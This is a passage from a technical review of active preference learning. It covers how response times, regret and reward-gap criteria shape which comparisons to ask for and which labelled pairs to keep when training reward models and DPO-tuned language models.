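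Choi and colleagues also tried choosing new clips for the list by disagreement. This helped on two tasks and hurt on a third, where they suggest it may have sampled too many similar clips. In their only test with human answers, one of the team gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task. The success rate was 91% with LiRE and 43% with separate pairs, both using the ratio formula.

### Response times

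People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this to estimate felt strength from ordinary choices, with a drift-diffusion model from psychology. The model treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and fluctuates randomly. On average, it drifts towards the better option at a rate v, which is the difference in utility. The person decides when the total reaches a or −a, where a measures how cautious they are. This gives

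P(choosing the first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)) and average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av).

The choice probability has the Bradley-Terry form, with a gap of 2av. In the table, a is 1 and time is in units of the average decision time for an exact tie.

| Bradley-Terry gap | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.39 |
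| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.20 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.10 |

On pair D, the two models predict the same choice, but one predicts that the person will take twice as long to make it. Response time could therefore show which model is right when the choice can't. It adds little for weak preferences, because people take almost as long to choose when the gap is 1 as when it is 0.1.

If choices are coded as 1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals v/a. The method computes this ratio for every question and fits a linear utility function to the ratios. It can't separate v from a, but dividing every utility by the same a doesn't change which option is best.

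Choices alone reveal little about strong preferences, so one remedy is to look for questions on which preferences are weak. This need not conflict with the advice to avoid near-ties, because two options can be about equally good and still differ in important ways. If a robot's owner barely prefers a long dry route to a short wet one, that shows roughly how many extra steps the owner would accept to avoid a puddle. Comparing two nearly identical walks down the same corridor shows nothing. A near-tie is a bad question when the models' predictions about it hardly differ, as on pair A, or when the answerer guesses and the program relies on a single answer.

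In a synthetic test, looking for weak preferences improved learning from choices, as long as preferences were neither too weak nor too strong. But the program knew the true preferences, and every question counted the same. In simulations built from three datasets of real choices and response times, the program had to guess which preferences were weak, and questions about them used up more of a fixed time budget. There, looking for weak preferences did worse than choosing questions without regard to preference strength. Learning from response times as well as choices, without looking for weak preferences, gave the best results on all three datasets.

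In this method, the strength signal changes how the program uses each answer but not which questions it asks. However, it makes questions on which people have strong preferences more useful, which weakens the case for avoiding them.

### When scales and delays mean something else

A slider position or a response time may measure something other than felt strength. One person moves the slider to the end for a slight preference, while another never moves it that far. A slow answer can come from a weak preference, but also from distraction, a cautious temperament or a hard-to-follow clip.

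Wilde and colleagues estimate a separate β for each person to account for differences between people. This works if a person uses the slider consistently and in proportion to the reward gap, but it can't correct for someone whose use of the slider drifts during a session or who treats the far end of the scale differently from the middle. Because noise was high in the pilot trials, the team suggested that their model of users may be inaccurate.

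The equivalent of β for response times is a. A cautious person has a higher a and takes longer on every question, which changes the scale of the estimates but not the order of the options. The drift-diffusion model also includes the time spent taking in the question, which is separate from thinking time and constant for each person. In the simulations, using the whole response time instead of the thinking time made little difference.

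It would probably matter more for video clips. If deciding an exact tie takes two seconds of thought, the two models predict average thinking times of 0.2 and 0.4 seconds for pair D. The time a person spends watching the two clips could easily vary by more than that, and they may decide before the clips end. Distraction is another problem, especially with crowd workers. The response-time paper suggests detecting it with eye-tracking, which would make the data much more expensive to collect.

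Another way to handle these problems is to use only the order of the signals. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks answers locally by response time, agreement between annotators or ratings of strength, instead of converting each signal into an absolute strength. The method doesn't need a drift-diffusion model or repeated questions, so it can use ordinary datasets with one answer per question. If someone takes twice as long on every question, the order of their answers stays the same. But if complicated clips consistently take longer to judge, ranking doesn't remove that bias unless the program compares them only with similarly complicated ones.

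LiRE uses neither sliders nor response times, but it asks several questions about each clip. When the budget is small and the clips take time to watch, I expect choices with an "equal" option to be more dependable than response times.

### What the strength tracks

A person may feel strongly about a clip for reasons that its summed reward doesn't include. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a clip that ends just before a speeding car crashes into a brick wall. In another clip, the car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

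Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − (return along the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a state if the robot acts as well as possible from there on. The chance of preferring a clip is then the logistic function of the other clip's regret minus its own.

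This reverses the preference in the maze example, where the owner preferred J→P→G, through the puddle, to S→J→K, the start of the dry route, with probability 0.95. The best return from J is 5 and the first clip returns 3, so its regret is 2. The second clip follows the best route, so its regret is 0. If preferences depend on regret, the owner prefers the second clip with probability 0.88.

It also changes which pairs are near-ties. Suppose every step has a reward of −1, and one clip shows two steps towards the goal while the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips return −2, so a criterion that avoids ties in return would reject the pair, although people could answer it easily. The scripts that tested S-EPOA and CLARIFY have the same limitation, because they measure difficulty by return. CLARIFY's encoder could adapt to real people, since it learns from the pairs they skip, whatever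 their reason for skipping.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world where actions had predictable results. The regret model predicted these preferences better than summed reward did and led to policies that fitted them better. They proved that unlimited answers based on regret would identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Answers based on summed reward don't guarantee this in some settings, such as when they contain no errors.

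The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less likely with an unfamiliar machine. When luck matters, it also assumes that they judge the decision and not the outcome, so a winning lottery ticket still counts as a bad purchase. Instructions and interface design may influence whether people judge the decision or the outcome.

If felt strength does track regret, the score for a pair should include state values, but they aren't enough on their own. A robot that starts beside the goal and wanders off passes through higher-value squares than one that starts far away and heads straight for the goal, even though the second robot acts better. The score therefore has to take each clip's return, add the value of its final state and subtract the value of its starting state. When both clips start in the same state, the starting values cancel.

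The program would also have to fit its reward models to the answers using regret. Using regret both to choose pairs and to fit the answers would remove the mismatch in OPRIDE, which chooses pairs by value but fits the answers by return. But V* depends on the reward being learned, so the program has to re-estimate V* as the reward changes, and offline it has only the recordings to estimate it from.

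## Reward gaps in choosing answers of language models to compare

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. The pool consists of prompts, each with several candidate responses. In most experiments, another model picks the better of two responses, as a cheap substitute for a person.

The developers first decide whether to pay for a label on each pair of answers. Once they have the label, they decide whether to train on the pair. Dropping a labelled pair saves no labelling cost, so it only makes sense if training on it would do harm or waste computation.

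Some developers fit a reward model to the labels, while others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each response an implicit reward, β ln(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the language model assigns to the response and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it. A pair's explicit margin is the absolute difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and its implicit margin is the absolute difference between their implicit rewards.

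### What one answer reveals about a linear reward

Suppose a response with features φ has reward w·φ, where the weights w are unknown. For a pair of responses with feature difference x = φ₁ − φ₂, a model with weights w predicts a reward gap of w·x. The logistic function of this gap, q, is the model's Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins. Unlike p, the share of votes in vote counting, q is a single model's prediction.

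Code the answer y as 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the answer is y ln q + (1−y) ln(1−q). Its derivative with respect to w is (y − q)x, and differentiating again gives −q(1−q)xxᵀ. The Fisher information is the expected value of this curvature with the sign reversed:

I = q(1−q) xxᵀ.

The outer product xxᵀ has x_i·x_j in row i and column j. With more curvature, the likelihood falls faster as the weights move away from the best fit, so the answers determine the weights more precisely. Information from separate comparisons adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the estimated weights.

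Although the answer is hardest to predict at a tie, q(1−q) is highest there because the probability also responds most to a change in the weights. Information is the square of that response divided by the variance of the answer, and this ratio equals q(1−q) with Bradley-Terry errors.

A tie still gives little information if the two responses are nearly identical, because their feature difference x is then close to zero. Lengthening x in a fixed direction makes xxᵀ grow with the square of the reward gap g, but it also pushes q towards 0 or 1, so the information is proportional to g²q(1−q).

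| Gap g | q | g²q(1−q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 |

A comparison gives the most information when the reward gap between the two responses is about 2.4, unless the responses differ in a direction in which the features' effects on the reward cancel out. In that case, the gap stays at zero and the information keeps growing as the responses become more different.

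### Two features, four pairs

To rank pairs, a program has to turn the information matrix into a single number. D-optimal design uses the determinant, which grows as the region of plausible weights shrinks. The Stanford lecture slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the increase in its logarithm from one more comparison as

ln(1 + q(1−q) xᵀΣx),

where Σ is the current covariance of the weights. The term xᵀΣx is the variance of the predicted gap. When that variance is small, half this score is approximately the information gain, so D-optimal design does much the same job without an ensemble.

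Suppose the features are accuracy and detail, the current weights are 2 and 1, and Σ is the identity matrix, so xᵀΣx is the squared length of x.

| Pair | Difference in accuracy and detail | Squared length | Gap | q(1−q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | +0.2, −0.3 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.03 |
| Accurate or detailed | +2, −3 | 13 | 1 | 0.197 | 1.27 |
| Somewhat better on both | +0.9, +0.6 | 1.17 | 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.09 |
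| Much better on both | +3, +2 | 13 | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |

The choice between accuracy and detail scores highest because it combines a large feature difference with a modest reward gap. The near-copies involve the same trade-off at a tenth of the size. The "much better" pair has an equally large feature difference, but the result of the comparison is known in advance. The "somewhat better" pair's feature difference is 70% smaller, but it scores about 20 times as high as the "much better" pair.

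Some designs leave out q(1−q), so they would rank the two pairs with a squared length of 13 equally. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that such designs are not guaranteed to be optimal.

The score also accounts for earlier questions. Asking about accuracy against detail a second time would score 0.54 instead of 1.27. If the estimated weights didn't change, the program would ask this kind of question eleven times before switching to the "somewhat better" pair.

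### Moderate gaps and near-ties before labelling

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied D-optimal design to reward models with several layers by treating the last hidden layer's output as the features. They used three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and two datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, considered 20,000 of the possible pairs and selected 125 to 1,000 of them.

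Across five runs per setting, the new reward models ranked test responses more accurately with D-optimal selection than with the other methods, picked better responses out of 500, and gave results that varied less between runs. The other methods included entropy, a batch version of information gain, and maximum difference, which favours the largest reward gaps.

Branislav Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to DPO in 2025. In the version that *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes, the features again come from the last layer, and q comes from the gap in implicit reward. Before training, the language model and its reference copy are identical, so the gap is zero and q is 0.5 for every pair. The program therefore starts by choosing pairs for their feature differences alone, and reward gaps affect its choices only as training changes the model.

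Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make a stronger case for near-ties. Their goal is to predict the right winner on every pair, however small the gap. Their program puts a confidence interval around each predicted gap and asks about the pair with the highest

distance from the centre of the interval to its edge − |predicted gap|.

The result is positive only if the interval contains zero, and it measures how much the interval must shrink before the winner is clear. If the interval is far from zero, there is no need to ask for another comparison, even if the interval is wide.

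Zhao and Jun show the advantage of their method with questions that share no features, so each must be settled separately. Suppose that 99 of 100 questions have a true reward gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, reducing uncertainty evenly across questions takes about 100/0.1² = 10,000 answers, and their method takes about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200. But half of those 200 answers are used to settle the near-tie, where picking the wrong response would lose only 0.1 in reward. They argue that a reward model should rank all responses correctly and not just find the best one, but leave open how much a correct full ranking improves the final language model.

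### When the largest gaps win

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got a very different result. They had 30 language models from 12 families answer about 60,000 prompts, and compared nine ways of selecting one pair of responses per prompt. A large language model labeled the pairs by scoring the responses. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each dataset. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for six of the methods.

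| Selection method | After DPO, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain preference probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS: two responses that may be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS: one likely best, one likely worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: largest gap on optimistic estimates | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: a large model against a small one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

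Melikidze and colleagues count differences of at least 0.008 on the four benchmarks and 0.02 on RewardBench 2 as significant. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs. Much of the lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended answers. Without it, DRTS still averages +0.083, compared with +0.036 for random pairs.

The DeltaQwen result shows that the benefit for DPO doesn't depend on the information in the labels. DeltaQwen pairs answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and treats the larger model's answer as preferred, without any labeling. It still had the highest DPO average. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, so pairing a good answer with a bad one is useful for training even if the label is predictable. DTS often pairs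 two strong answers, which gives DPO much less contrast to learn from.

Choosing pairs with large gaps doesn't always help, though. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used DPO while the language model kept generating new candidates. They first selected the prompts with the most unpredictable responses, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5. The selected pairs hardly improved win rates over random ones, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

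Two differences from *ActiveUltraFeedback* probably matter. All the candidates came from the model in training, so they presumably varied less in quality than answers from 30 models. The program also measured gaps by implicit reward, which is zero for every response at the start, so it can't rank the first pairs.

Selection prevented some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to be harmless with the small classifier as judge, its score on general benchmarks changed by −12.4 ± 14.1 points with random pairs and −0.4 ± 0.8 with selected pairs. Some of the runs with random pairs had collapsed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

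### Which labelled pairs to keep

Some studies recommend keeping labelled pairs with large explicit margins, and others recommend keeping those with small implicit margins. A large explicit margin suggests a real difference in quality, while a small implicit margin suggests that the language model hasn't yet learned the difference. In DPO, the size of an update is proportional to 1 − σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m is the implicit margin, meaning the gap in implicit reward in the label's favour. This factor is 0.5 when m is 0 but only 0.007 when m is 5, so a pair the model already ranks confidently in the label's favour has little effect on it.

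The rules conflict when both margins are large or both are small. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combine them into a score called alignment potential:

|explicit gap| − |implicit gap|.

The absolute values matter when the two models rank the answers differently. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model favoured the right one by 5.5. Subtracting the signed gaps gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average for the dataset, so the program would have kept a mislabelled pair. Alignment potential, which subtracts the absolute gaps, gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

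Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential, about 24,000 pairs. Their win rates on the Arena-Hard benchmark were 4.7 and 7.1 points higher than with a random 40%. Selecting by alignment potential also did better than selecting by either margin alone. They trained mainly with SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides a response's log-probability by its length and needs no reference copy of the model, so its implicit margins aren't zero at the start of training.

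They also prove that training on the pairs where the explicit and implicit gaps differ most takes less than half as many steps as training on random pairs. This difference is OPRIDE's score, with the reward model and the language model as the two models. But the proof assumes that the reward model is correct and that the program is given exact preference probabilities, so the smaller number of steps doesn't show that fewer labels would be enough.

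### Where the conflict comes from

These scores differ for the same gaps, as the four test pairs show. For alignment potential, model 1 in the table is the reward model and model 2 is the language model. The other columns use the average of the two gaps as the prediction and half the distance between them as its uncertainty.

| Pair | Predicted gaps | D-optimal: q(1−q) × variance | Zhao and Jun | DeltaUCB: optimistic gap | Alignment potential |
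|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1, −0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | +5, −5 | 6.25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | +10, +1 | 0.08 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| D | +20, +10 | 0.000008 | −10 | 20 | 10 |

B is still the best question for learning a reward, but alignment potential gives it a score of zero. That is reasonable in Huang and colleagues' experiments, because the label comes from the reward model and adds no independent evidence. If a careful person had labelled B, dropping it would discard the most useful of the four answers. D is useless for learning the reward but may be a good training pair, since both models agree on the winner and the language model still underestimates the gap.

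Label noise explains less of the conflict than one might expect. Melikidze and colleagues argue that large gaps give a cleaner training signal, but for learning a reward, the formula already allows for Bradley-Terry errors and still favours moderate gaps. Adding random errors strengthens the case for them. If the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, q(1−q) must be replaced by a smaller factor, which is 0.20 instead of 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.0007 instead of 0.0066 at a gap of 5. A surprising answer to an easy question is then probably a slip, so it reveals little about the reward.

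The training objective explains more. DeltaQwen's pairs produced the best DPO result and the worst reward model, although the labels were the same in both cases. Noise in the labels can't account for that reversal. Huang and colleagues' results also depend on the objective. When they added 10,000 pairs selected by explicit margin to Llama's training data, the win rate on Arena-Hard was 32.6% with SimPO, against 28.5% with unselected pairs. With DPO, the selected pairs did worse, at 31.4% against 35.0%. (The selected pairs also used rewritten prompts, so the selection rule may not be the only cause.)

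The objective doesn't explain why DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table. The unusually varied pool may be the reason. When answers come from 30 models, two answers with very different rewards probably have very different features too, and large feature differences are informative.

Advice to choose pairs with large margins also needs to specify where the margins come from. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and those from an external reward model. Even two reward models with similar benchmark scores could disagree, with one giving a large margin to a pair that the other scored as nearly equal. Implicit margins from language models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, but related models may share mistakes. *Less is More* therefore converts margins from several sources into probabilities before combining them.

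### What carries over to recorded behaviour

The Fisher information formula applies directly to segments if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In that case, x is the difference between the two segments' feature totals. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies D-optimal design to reinforcement learning. According to the paper, finding the best batch of questions exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, but the log-determinant allows an efficient approximation. The log-determinant also discourages near-duplicate questions, which would help an offline program that has to choose several at once.

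The features are a bigger obstacle. Shen and colleagues use representations that a language model learned from a vast amount of text, and they acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of those representations. A robot's reward network trained on only ten answers may not have useful features in its last layer. Training the features on the unlabelled recordings first could help.

In these experiments, the judge usually scores a whole response at once. Nothing relevant happens after the response ends, so its reward and its value are practically the same. That isn't true of a short clip of a robot, so results on language models can't settle whether a program should compare segments by return or by value. (The distinction would return if people compared single turns from the middle of a long conversation.)

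Large gaps are also unlikely to help offline reward learning as much as they help DPO. DPO trains the policy directly on the two responses in each pair, so selecting a pair also selects training examples. In the usual offline procedure, a comparison affects the policy only through the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues' reward-model results are therefore more relevant than their DPO results. DeltaUCB's improvement was about 1.2 times that of random pairs for reward models, compared with 2.6 times after DPO. Methods that learn a policy from comparisons without a reward model, such as Contrastive Preference Learning, might benefit more from large gaps.

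Discarding labelled pairs makes little sense with a budget of ten answers, because keeping the best 40% would leave only four.
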